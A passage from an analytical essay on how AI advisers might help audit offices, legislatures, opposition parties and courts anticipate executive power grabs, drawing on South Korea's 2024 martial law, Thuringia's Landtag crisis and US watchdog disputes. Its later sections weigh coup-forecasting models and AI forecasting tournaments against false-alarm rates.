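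They then compared years of unified government with years of divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber. Their statistical model allowed for war, inflation, the size of government and differences between individual presidents. From 1905 to 1944, the coefficient for divided government was 0.44. Because the model uses the logarithm of the number of orders, this means presidents issued 55% more orders under divided government (e^0.44 ≈ 1.55). From 1945 to 2013, the coefficient was −0.11, which means they issued 10% fewer.

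Splitting the century in two doesn't show that staff made the difference, so Bolton and Thrower also ran the model on the whole period with direct measures of capacity. One was the number of committee staff. With S staff, the estimated effect of divided government on the logarithm of orders is

1.68 − 0.24 × ln(S).

With 300 staff, as in 1914, the formula gives 0.31, or about 36% more orders under divided government. With 2,500 staff, it gives −0.20, or about 18% fewer. The effect changes sign at roughly 1,100 staff. The other measure, total legislative branch spending, produced the same pattern.

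The evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. Only six of the forty years before 1945 had divided government, although the result held when Bolton and Thrower used the ideological distance between president and Congress in place of divided government. They had staff numbers for just three years before 1947 and filled the gaps by assuming steady change between the known figures. The later decrease is less certain than the earlier increase. If the second period starts in 1946 instead of 1945, the p-value for the decrease rises to 0.113, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

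Congress also didn't gain staff at random. It reformed itself just after a world war, and in the same year a new law required agencies to give notice of many new rules and invite comments. Publication of executive orders had become compulsory a decade earlier. Bolton and Thrower reasonably count such changes as part of capacity, but this means their results can't isolate the effect of analysts. They did test whether growth in the president's own resources explained the pattern and found that it didn't.

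Presidents can also switch to other tools. *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism*, which covers 1946 to 2020, confirms that they issue fewer executive orders under divided government but finds that they become more likely to use memoranda and other less visible directives. They may therefore be hiding some of their unilateral action rather than cutting back on it, which would make an outside analyst's work harder.

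Bolton and Thrower's 2021 book, *Checks in the Balance*, extended the argument to state governors. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, the book defines capacity as a legislature's resources together with its policymaking powers, so a legislature with many analysts but few powers would not count as strong. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) argue in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* that executives are freer to act alone when the parties are polarised and the majority is narrow, because the legislature is less able to retaliate.

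This research mostly concerns lawful directives. It gives some reason to think that expert staff help a legislature hold a president to the law in ordinary times. A president who is ready to ignore the law is a different case, and South Korea faced one in December 2024.

### South Korea's opposition saw martial law coming

On 21 August 2024, Kim Min-seok, a leading member of South Korea's opposition Democratic Party, said he was convinced that the government was preparing martial law. His evidence was mostly public. President Yoon Suk Yeol had just nominated Kim Yong-hyun, the head of his security service and an old schoolmate, as defence minister, and had begun to warn of "anti-state forces" inside the country.

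At the nominee's confirmation hearing on 2 September, opposition members asked him about a more specific clue, a meeting with the heads of the army's special warfare, capital defence and counterintelligence commands. He replied that the public would not accept martial law and that the army would not obey. The president's office and the ruling party dismissed the warnings as a conspiracy theory.

Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December, and all three commands sent troops. The opposition had recognised the signs and identified the people involved, but did not know the date. Kim Min-seok had also expected the government to use a clash with North Korea as its pretext. Yoon's declaration instead focused on the opposition's impeachments and budget cuts, although prosecutors later accused him of trying to provoke North Korea with drone flights.

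In September, Democratic Party members introduced a bill to require parliament's consent for martial law in peacetime and to protect its members from arrest. Parliament hadn't passed the bill by December, so they had to rely on Article 77 of the constitution. It requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament, 151 out of 300, demand it.

Members rushed to the building, and some climbed the fence to get past the police. The Democratic Party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast live from his car and asked citizens to come too. Parliamentary staff piled up furniture to hold back the soldiers. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 4 December, about two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Before dawn, Yoon agreed to lift it.

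It is hard to tell how much the August warning contributed. It had made the possibility familiar, and members who had spent September drafting a martial law bill presumably knew which vote they needed. But Lee said afterwards that when his wife showed him the news he took it for a deepfake, which doesn't suggest that the party was expecting it. Many South Koreans also remembered military rule and needed no forecast to recognize what was happening. Forethought credits commanders who refused orders with probably preventing something worse.

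An AI adviser might not have improved much on the opposition's detection, since a few politicians managed it mainly from appointments and speeches, but nobody outside their own camp believed them. A forecast that the ruling party had its own reasons to trust, as Shulman proposed, might have helped more, as might rehearsing how to get 151 people into the chamber at night.

### The scenario that came true in Thuringia

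In Germany, researchers did this work instead of politicians. In 2023 the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog began the Thüringen-Projekt, led by the site's founder, Maximilian Steinbeis, to study what an authoritarian party could do with lawful powers in Thuringia, an eastern German state where the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was leading in the polls. The researchers studied the state's constitution and laws, spoke to people who applied them, and wrote scenarios showing where a party could exploit a gap. In effect, they worked out, without secret information, how a power grab would proceed.

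One scenario was about electing the president of the Landtag, the state parliament. The largest party had the right to nominate a candidate, but the rules were unclear about what would happen if the other parties kept voting that candidate down. The project recommended letting every party nominate someone. The Landtag did not change the rule before the September 2024 state election, in which the AfD came first with 32 of the 88 seats.

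On 26 September, the new Landtag met with its oldest member, an AfD politician, presiding. He refused to let the majority vote on changing the rule. The Christian Democrats went to the state's constitutional court, which ruled against him the following evening. On 28 September, the Landtag adopted the recommended rule change, which could have prevented the crisis if adopted earlier, and elected a Christian Democrat as its president.

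Other proposals required amending the state constitution, which takes a two-thirds majority. For example, the project wanted to clarify how many votes a candidate for head of government needs in the third round of voting. The project had identified the danger in time, but the parties in the Landtag that could have passed these amendments did not do so before the election. Afterwards the AfD held more than a third of the seats and could block any amendment.

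In December 2024, the German federal parliament amended the constitution to protect the Federal Constitutional Court, with the Bundestag voting 600 to 69 in favour. The amendment wrote into the constitution that the court has sixteen judges in two senates and that judges serve a single twelve-year term. Previously, a simple majority could have changed these rules. The amendment also allowed for a way to break the deadlock if one chamber of parliament fails to elect a new judge. The rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected remains only in ordinary law.

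The Thüringen-Projekt deserves at most a share of the credit. It drew attention to how easily a party could misuse weak rules, and its account of Thuringia became very topical that September, when the federal parties were already working on the amendment. But the project studied a state, not the federal court. Politicians who supported the amendment pointed mainly to Poland and Hungary, where governments had brought constitutional courts under their control years before the project began, so these politicians would probably have had enough reason to act without it.

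### When a correct finding changes little

A warning is easier to use when the recipient can act on it alone. South Korea's parliament needed to hold only one vote to end martial law, because the constitution obliged the president to comply. GAO's experience with impoundment has been less encouraging, even though the 1974 law gave Congress both analysts and a rule limiting impoundment.

For decades that rule mostly worked. Joyce reports that presidents asked to cancel $92 billion of spending between 1974 and 2020, and Congress approved $25 billion of it. But in 2019 the Trump administration withheld almost $400 million in aid to Ukraine without that approval. The House had already impeached the president over the affair when GAO found the withholding illegal in January 2020, and the Senate later acquitted him.

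GAO found another violation in 2025, when the administration held back money for electric vehicles. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, called GAO's findings "non-events with no consequence". The following month, the Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut GAO's budget by 49% (Duffany, 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*). The committee's chairman said he wanted to curtail "liberal initiatives", while a senior Democrat on the committee saw the cut as punishment for the findings. The cut did not become law, but it would have ended the technology work that GAO had taken over from OTA. The president couldn't simply dismiss GAO's head, as he had dismissed many inspectors general that January, but GAO was still threatened by the legislature it serves.

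Better analysis would not have changed either impoundment case, because Congress already had a finding and lacked a majority willing to enforce it. In Thuringia, the researchers who had the analysis could not vote on it, and the parties that could vote waited until a two-thirds majority was no longer possible. An AI adviser could have given any of these institutions a faster or more detailed warning, but it would have helped most where somebody had both a reason to act and a power they could still use. The South Korean opposition had both, so it could do more with a few public clues than Congress did with a formal legal finding.

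## What each institution could do with a warning

A watchdog will often see evidence of a power grab before a legislature or court does, because its auditors read the government's accounts and contracts every day. But it has to rely on legislatures and courts to end a state of emergency or annul a decree. An AI adviser would therefore do different work in each institution, and some of it would have little to do with forecasting.

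### Watchdogs

Most watchdogs can demand records, question officials and publish what they find, but they can't make anyone act on it. The comptroller general, who heads the US Congress's audit office (GAO), is an exception and can sue to release money that a president is withholding, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). American inspectors general can report particularly serious problems to the head of their department, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress. This works badly if the head of the department is involved in the problem.

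A full audit takes months, but a watchdog can answer a narrow legal question in days. On Friday, 25 September 2026, President Donald Trump announced that he would cancel more than $800 million of spending. The money would expire when the fiscal year ended the following Wednesday. On Tuesday, the Government Accountability Office told Congress that the cancellation was illegal (*Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, 2026). But Congress had almost no chance of acting in time because the House of Representatives was out of session until after the November election, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

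An AI adviser could help a watchdog most by reading the records of several ministries together. In the case of the president who expects to lose an election, one auditor might see the money going to the presidential guard, and another might see the fuel bill for moving the brigade. An adviser that reads both sets of accounts could show one person both expenses. It could also suggest which records to copy while the auditors still have access.

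That access can end abruptly. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their departments then shut them out of their devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Storch v. Hegseth*. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, but he gave neither.

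Eight of the 17 fired watchdogs sued in February. They asked for emergency relief, and Judge Ana Reyes refused it the same day. In September she ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them. She found that they had not shown irreparable harm and pointed out that Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, as CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reported. By then the Senate had already confirmed one replacement.

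Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator whose members Congress had protected from removal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. In July, almost 18 months after the dismissals, the inspectors general had won no relief, and Reyes was still scheduling the next round of motions in their case.

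A new president may simply want different watchdogs, so dismissing them isn't itself a power grab. But the dismissals show that a watchdog can lose its role long before a court decides whether it should have kept it. If an inspector general's AI adviser ran on the department's network, a dismissed inspector general would lose the analysis along with the email account, but a copy held by the legislature would survive. The 30-day notice period also matters more than the ruling makes it seem, because an inspector general could use it to finish a report and brief a committee.

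GAO is better protected, because it belongs to Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. It is vulnerable when the post falls vacant, as it did on 30 December 2025. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three candidates to the president. In November 2026 the White House nominated Eric Ueland without that process. He was a deputy director of OMB, the president's budget office, which GAO had found 12 times to be in breach of the law on withholding money. His superior, Russell Vought, had said that GAO "shouldn't exist".

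On 1 December a Senate committee approved Ueland's nomination eight to seven along party lines, a month before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* quotes a letter from 540 former GAO employees, who warned that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Ueland told the committee he was nobody's "stooge", and said he had avoided reading GAO's findings against his own office so as not to prejudge them. Republican senator Thom Tillis refused to let party leaders include Ueland in a vote on a group of nominees, and the full Senate had not yet voted on his nomination.

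The head of a watchdog decides what its analysts investigate, and would presumably also decide what they may ask an AI adviser. Eric Ueland, the White House's GAO nominee, had suggested in April 2026 that AI could review executive orders and budget memos to check that they matched the president's intent, according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. That may be a reasonable use of AI inside the White House, but a watchdog would need to check whether the documents complied with the law.

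GAO has also lost people who could run such a system. Although the proposed cut to its budget failed, almost 200 employees left, and its acting head said the information technology group was "particularly hard hit". In FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*, a director there described introducing AI and strengthening security with fewer staff. An AI adviser also can't analyse records that GAO doesn't receive, and Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that OMB had refused to cooperate with GAO's audits, as WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reported.

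### Majorities, committees and minorities

A legislature has more power than any watchdog, but that power is divided among groups within it. A majority can pass laws, refuse money and, in many countries, end a state of emergency. The size of the majority needed to end an emergency varies. South Korea's parliament needed only a majority of its members to end martial law in 2024. In the United States, the president can veto a resolution that ends an emergency, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

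A committee can summon witnesses and demand documents. In the US Congress, the majority party controls most of these decisions. If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress refers the case for prosecution to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

Some countries give parliamentary minorities formal rights. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the federal parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, and a third can make its president call a session. Any minority with enough seats can use such rights, as Thuringia's other parties found when the AfD won enough seats to block constitutional amendments.

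A legislature's usual weakness is that the executive's party often holds the majority. Ordinary oversight is also slow, taking months of letters and hearings, but a vote can take an hour if the members are in the building.

For a majority, an AI adviser could keep a resolution ready to end an emergency and check it against the constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help Congress quickly negotiate and draft bipartisan laws in response to abuses. For a committee, an adviser could compare a minister's testimony with budget papers and find the question the minister didn't answer. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of designing the executive's AI to comply with congressional subpoenas automatically, which would make it harder for officials to stall. For a minority, an adviser could work out which procedures 50 members can start without anyone's permission.

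Parliaments have so far bought AI for other purposes. They use it to transcribe debates, draft amendments, sort public submissions and answer routine questions, according to *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, a University of Birmingham article by Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy.

It also matters who controls the tool. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that legislators give up their own power if they use AI mainly to apply their party leaders' positions. They prefer a tool that each member controls exclusively. Backbenchers in the president's party most need to be able to ask questions without their leaders seeing them.

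### Opposition parties

An opposition party can publicise a warning within minutes, without waiting for a committee chair or a judge. It can also go to court and organise its supporters. It has few public powers, however, and depends on the rights the legislature gives its members.

Getting evidence from the government can be slow. The Democratic National Committee asked the US departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense for records about sending troops to polling places, ballot drop boxes or election offices. *Democratic National Committee v. US Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) records that on 13 July 2026, eight months after the requests and less than four months before the November election, a judge was still considering a status report on them. A party relying on the courts might therefore learn of such a deployment late, though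 the requests aren't evidence that anyone was planning one.

An opposition party's AI adviser would work mostly on public material, such as appointments, speeches, procurement notices and reports from local organisers. South Korea's opposition recognised the danger of martial law from little more than such material, without AI. An adviser could add a chronology that gives a source and the most plausible innocent explanation for every entry. It could also draft court papers in advance and identify who has the legal right to file them, since a judge may dismiss a strong case if the wrong person brings it.

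An opposition party would have trouble getting its warnings believed, because everyone knows that it gains from accusing the government. It could build credibility by also publishing the cases where its AI adviser examined a suspicious decree and found nothing wrong.

### Courts

Courts can void unlawful acts, issue urgent orders and punish people who disobey. But they must usually wait for someone to bring a case, and they rely on others to enforce their decisions. In the United States, the marshals who carry out federal court orders belong to the Justice Department.

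A court can hear an urgent request within hours, and Thuringia's constitutional court settled the dispute over the state parliament's opening session in about a day. Final rulings can take much longer. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) ruled on a federal prosecutor's dismissal 15 months after it happened. A judge who doubts that an injury is permanent may refuse an urgent order, as Reyes did, and a cautious judge might think the harm from holding an election three months late could be repaired. AI could make this worse. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the executive may use it to act too quickly for courts to intervene, so people would have to seek a remedy after the harm.

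Judges already use AI to help them decide disputes. Schneier and Sanders describe how the American judge Kevin Newsom consulted it about the ordinary meaning of words in a statute. A court might also ask an AI adviser whether the president is secretly plotting. That would be much more dangerous for a judge, because the president might soon be a party in her courtroom. It raises questions about her impartiality, which are part of whether the whole proposal is legitimate.

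The second is to help the court prepare to keep working and to deal with an executive that disobeys it. Court administrators could do this without taking a view of any particular president. They need to know where judges would sit if soldiers closed the courthouse, how many judges make a quorum, how the public could tell a real order from a forged one, and what to do if the police won't carry out an order. American federal courts can appoint someone other than a marshal to serve many of their orders, and can fine an official who disobeys. An adviser could run exercises in which a marshal refuses to serve an order or a ministry claims it never received the ruling, and staff could then fix whatever went wrong.

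### An election postponed by decree

Suppose the president who expects to lose plans to postpone the election by emergency decree. The president's party holds 110 of the legislature's 200 seats, and the opposition holds 90. The constitution fixes election day. A majority of all members, 101, can end an emergency, any 50 can start an inquiry, and any 67 can recall the legislature from recess. These numbers are invented, but the rules resemble those of several real countries.

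Each institution sees a different part of the preparation.

| Institution | Signs it could see | What its AI adviser could add |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Extra money for the presidential guard, an unpaid bill for printing ballots | A comparison with the same weeks before earlier elections |
| Legislative committee | A minister who avoids confirming the election date, defence papers that mention the brigade's move | The contradictions between witnesses, and the questions that would resolve them |
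| Opposition party | Speeches about unrest, new appointments, local reports that nobody has booked the polling stations | A dated chronology with an innocent explanation beside each sign |
| Constitutional court | Little, until someone files a case | A tested plan for an urgent hearing and for serving an order that officials may resist |

Six weeks before the vote, all these signs could still be harmless. A price dispute may be delaying payment of the printing bill, and the brigade may be on a planned exercise. An adviser with the audit office's records might put the chance of a postponement at 15%. The sensible steps are those that do little damage if the alarm is false. The audit office asks the finance ministry why it hasn't paid the printer, copies the relevant accounts and sends the committee a factual note. The committee calls the head of the election commission and asks for written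 confirmation of the date. If the committee's majority refuses, 50 opposition members can start an inquiry and ask the same questions. Court administrators test their emergency procedures, as they do before every election.

With one week left, the ballots still haven't been printed and a newspaper has published part of a draft decree. The audit office no longer has time for an audit, and a report that took seven days to pass through a minister's office would arrive on election day. It can still confirm in public that the ministry hasn't paid. The opposition uses its 67 votes to recall the legislature and asks members to stay near the capital. Its lawyers could ask the court to block the decree, but the judges may reject the request as premature because no decree exists yet. The adviser could help by finding something the court can already rule on. If electoral law required the government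 to deliver the ballots by a date that has passed, the party can ask the court to order the government to print and deliver them.

On the evening before the vote, the president signs the decree. The opposition files the petition that its lawyers prepared weeks earlier. The court holds an urgent hearing and suspends the decree if the judges agree that it is unlawful. They address their order to the election commission as well as the president, because the commission can open the polling stations. The audit office gives its records to the court and to the legislature, which meets to vote on ending the emergency. By this stage the advisers have little left to forecast, but they can help staff confirm that the text of the decree is genuine and track which members have reached the chamber.

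The opposition has 90 votes and needs 11 more from the president's own party. Even with those votes, the polling stations will open only if thousands of election workers turn up and the brigade stays in its barracks.

### Why everyone needs to know that the others know

The 11 members may all want the emergency to end and still vote with the president. Suppose that exactly 11 members of his party are willing to consider voting against him, so the motion needs all of them. A member who supports the motion gains 4 if it passes, and loses 6 if it fails and the president punishes her. If she stays loyal, she gets 0. With p as the chance that the other ten will all support the motion, she should support it too if

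4p − 6(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p has to be above 0.6. Suppose she thinks each of the ten is 95% likely to support it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, so she stays loyal. If her colleagues reason the same way, they stay loyal too.

Private warnings may not change this. Suppose the chief auditor briefs each of the 11 alone and convinces them all that the decree is a power grab. None of them knows who else has been briefed, and each thinks there is an 80% chance that any given colleague has been. Even if every briefed colleague were certain to support the motion, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so none of the members acts, although all 11 have received the warning.

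If the auditor instead reads the warning aloud in the chamber, each member sees the others hear it. Game theorists call the result common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. The members learn nothing new about the president, but they now know that their colleagues can't claim ignorance either.

Common knowledge doesn't guarantee they will act, because a member who still expects the others to stay loyal will stay loyal herself. A few spare votes would help. If 14 members were willing, each with the same 95% chance of acting, she could be 99.7% sure that at least ten of the other 13 would join her, although some might be tempted to let the others take the risk. The members could also sign a joint declaration that the clerk publishes only when it has 11 signatures, so that nobody has to go first.

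Barry Weingast set out the broader problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and loses power only if both challenge him. Any group that challenges him suffers some loss. The ruler can therefore violate the rights of one group while buying off the other. If the situation repeats, the groups may learn to defend each other, but the model is equally consistent with the ruler continuing to exploit one of them. Weingast thought that citizens would rarely solve this problem without help, because they disagree about what a ruler may do. A constitution, or a pact between political leaders, can help by settling in advance which acts both groups will treat as a violation.

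If an AI adviser only tells legislators that an election has a 30% chance of being postponed, they can argue about the figure until election day. They would do better to agree six weeks ahead on a few dated tests, such as whether the ministry has paid for the ballots by a certain day, and on what they will do if the government fails one. The adviser could help draft the tests, and members of the president's party might accept them while they still believed the government would pass.

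Soldiers face a similar choice. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana and collected data on coup attempts worldwide. He argued that officers choose sides largely based on what they expect other officers to do, because they don't want to end up on the losing side or fight their fellow soldiers. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain, often by taking over a broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 did this badly. They let state television news show Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, so viewers could see that the outcome was still open.

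In a self-coup the president starts with an advantage, because soldiers and officials expect one another to keep obeying him. If nobody speaks publicly, that expectation holds. A court ruling and a recorded vote, both shown live, give an election worker or a brigade commander some reason to think that others will also refuse to obey. A public warning can therefore matter even when most people already suspect what the president is doing. However, neither Weingast nor Singh tested forecasts, and Singh's evidence comes mainly from military coups, so it may apply less well to a president who uses decrees.

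Publicity can also help the president. He may act sooner once he knows that others have noticed, and if a public warning gets no response, everyone learns that nobody is ready to resist him. He could broadcast forgeries or false news of his own success, as the officers in Forethought's scenario do through the armed forces' AI system. The speaker and the chief justice would therefore have to agree beforehand how to make an announcement, and tell the public how to check that it is real.

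## How reliable AI warnings are, and whether several advisers are better than one

An auditor who tells the legislature that the president is planning a power grab can't easily take it back. Before she relies on an AI adviser, she needs to know how often its alarms are right and how many plots it would miss. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people and AI systems put probabilities on the same events and the organisers score them afterwards. AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters in some tournaments, but the questions are mostly about events that nobody is trying to hide.

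### AI forecasters against skilled humans

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In the paper that introduced the test, *ForecastBench* (2024), the best AI models did worse than superforecasters. By July 2026 several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

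The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. The institute's test found no clear difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters, though that doesn't prove they are equal. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time.

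The human forecasts in the comparison are also old, because superforecasters last took part in ForecastBench in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but the institute that runs ForecastBench gives the same caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

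Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared their forecasts with that price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An auditor worried about a secret plan may have no well-informed market price to start from.

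The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a more recent comparison between January and April 2026, with 173 AI bots and ten professional forecasters who had 99 questions in common. Metaculus (2026) combined the professionals into one team and the best bots into another. The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, where zero is a tie, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes/no questions and better on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

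On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches. The article credits AI with doing a week's research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, but warns that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and sometimes miss connections that people would make. Missing connections would be a serious fault in an adviser whose job is to connect a decree, a brigade and a budget transfer.

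Tournament scores also mix important questions with trivial ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that the main benchmarks include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings, so a high average score doesn't show that a system forecasts politics well.

### Forecasting threats to American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, ran a more relevant comparison for *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). It collected forecasts from 568 political scientists, the Metaculus crowd and three AI companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) on questions such as whether the president would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court.

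The AI systems found facts that the human forecasters had missed. One question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. The Metaculus crowd put the chance at 7%. Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because Nancy Lacore, a recently retired vice admiral, had already filed to run for Congress. Mantic missed her candidacy and gave 24%.

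The same thoroughness produced false alarms. Preseen gave a 67% chance that, by the end of 2026, the president or another executive official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order. FutureSearch gave 14% and Mantic 8%. On this and three other questions, at least one AI gave a high probability based on the possibility that past events already counted, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient. An auditor who subscribed only to Preseen might have warned the legislature about something that hadn't happened.

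On questions about 2027 and 2028, which past events couldn't settle, the median AI forecast and the Metaculus crowd agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.88. But they disagreed again about court orders. The crowd put the chance of an instruction not to enforce a court order at 45%, while the three AIs put it between 11% and 17%. It may take until the end of 2028 to learn which was more accurate, so for now these figures measure agreement more than accuracy.

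Preparing a response requires conditional forecasts, such as whether the brigade would stay in its barracks if the court ruled first. Bright Line Watch asked forecasters to assume that an event had happened and estimate what would follow, but FutureSearch failed to make the assumption in at least one answer. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. AI may therefore be better at warning of a power grab than at comparing ways to stop it.

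### Statistical forecasts of coups

Political scientists have long forecast coups from statistics about countries rather than clues about particular plots. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) used monthly data on up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014 and counted 45 changes of leader that broke a country's laws and conventions.

Their model gave Thailand a 9% chance of such a change within six months, and the army seized power there in May 2014. In a comment on Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), Beger called this 50 times the base rate, but he compared a six-month forecast with a monthly rate (45 events in about 27,000 observations). The six-month base rate is about 1%, so Thailand's risk was about nine times the usual level.

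Coup forecasts are hard to use as alarms because even the highest probabilities are low. For 2017, the highest forecast risk of a coup attempt was 12%, in Burundi, and Turkey's was 10%, according to Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017*. If ten countries each have a 10% risk, one should have a coup attempt on average, so treating all ten forecasts as alarms should produce an average of nine false alarms.

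The models also miss cases. Rebels drove Yemen's president from the capital in early 2015, but Yemen was not among the forecast's top five countries for that half-year. The highest forecast risk was only 5.8%, according to Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015).

*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later model from the International Monetary Fund gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020–23, which were not in its training data. Whether the model is a good alarm also depends on how many countries received a high probability but had no coup.

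Forecasters often measure this trade-off with a ROC curve, which plots the share of coups a model catches against the share of quiet periods in which it raises a false alarm. The curve can look good even when most alarms are wrong. Suppose a model caught 60% of the 45 leadership changes and raised a false alarm in 5% of the 27,000 quiet months. It would catch 27 events and raise 1,350 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (2017) therefore also uses a precision-recall curve, which shows the share of alarms that are right. Both curves cover every possible alarm threshold, so someone still has to choose a threshold to give the model a single hit rate and false-alarm rate.

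A more basic problem is that a president who postpones an election stays in office, so this kind of self-coup wouldn't count as a change of leader in Beger and colleagues' data.

### Why self-coups are hard to test

None of these tests shows what share of self-coups an AI adviser would catch, or how often it would raise a false alarm. Measuring a 60% detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 92 attempted self-coups. If each of 168 countries had a 1% chance of an attempt every year, it would take about 55 years to observe that many.

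Researchers could save time by testing AI on past self-coups, but the AI may already know how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably work. It also describes a study in which models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. An AI adviser following a president's preparations over six weeks would need to update its forecasts well.

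A realistic test would also need to limit each adviser to the documents its institution could have had at the time. The public record of an old case often includes evidence from later trials, which nobody outside the plot had then. A test without internal orders and accounts would underestimate what an audit office's adviser could do, since the office may have access to them, but including all of them would overestimate what an opposition party's adviser could do.

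Even afterwards, it can be unclear whether a warning was right. In May 2022 Mali's military government said it had foiled a coup, and sceptics suspected that it had made up or exaggerated the plot for its own purposes. CoupCast, a project that forecasts coups with machine learning, had shown a significant risk that month, according to IGCC's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali*. But the risk could have been high whether or not the plot was real. If a warning makes a president abandon a plan, whoever scores the warning may also record it as a false alarm.

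Institutions could test advisers on invented cases instead. They could ask experienced auditors to write the records of a ministry in an ordinary year, add signs of a plot to half the copies, and count how often each adviser correctly identifies which copies contain them. This would measure whether an adviser can connect the clues its testers thought of, though a real president who was plotting might leave different ones.

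### Four advisers and one rare event

Suppose, using made-up figures, that someone attempts a power grab in 1% of years, and that an AI adviser catches 60% of attempts and raises a false alarm in 5% of years without an attempt. Only about one in nine of its alarms would be real, because attempts are so rare.

In 1,000 years there would be ten attempts and 990 quiet years. The adviser would catch six attempts and raise 49.5 false alarms. Only six of its 55.5 alarms, about 11%, would be right.

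Suppose the country has four such advisers whose mistakes are independent. In a year with an attempt, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so acting on any alarm catches 97% of attempts. But in a quiet year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Only 5% of the years with an alarm would then include an attempt.

Requiring two advisers to agree works better. The country would catch 82% of attempts and get a false alarm in 1.4% of years without an attempt, so an alarm would be right about 37% of the time. Requiring three to agree would make alarms right 91% of the time, but the country would miss more than half of the attempts.

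These gains disappear if the four advisers always make the same mistakes, because they then amount to one adviser. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the four act as one adviser in half of all years and judge independently in the other half.

| When the country acts | Attempts caught, independent advisers | Alarms that are right, independent advisers | Attempts caught, same answer in half of years | Alarms that are right, same answer in half of years |
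|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of four raises an alarm | 97% | 5% | 79% | 6% |
| At least two agree | 82% | 37% | 71% | 18% |
| At least three agree | 48% | 91% | 54% | 18% |

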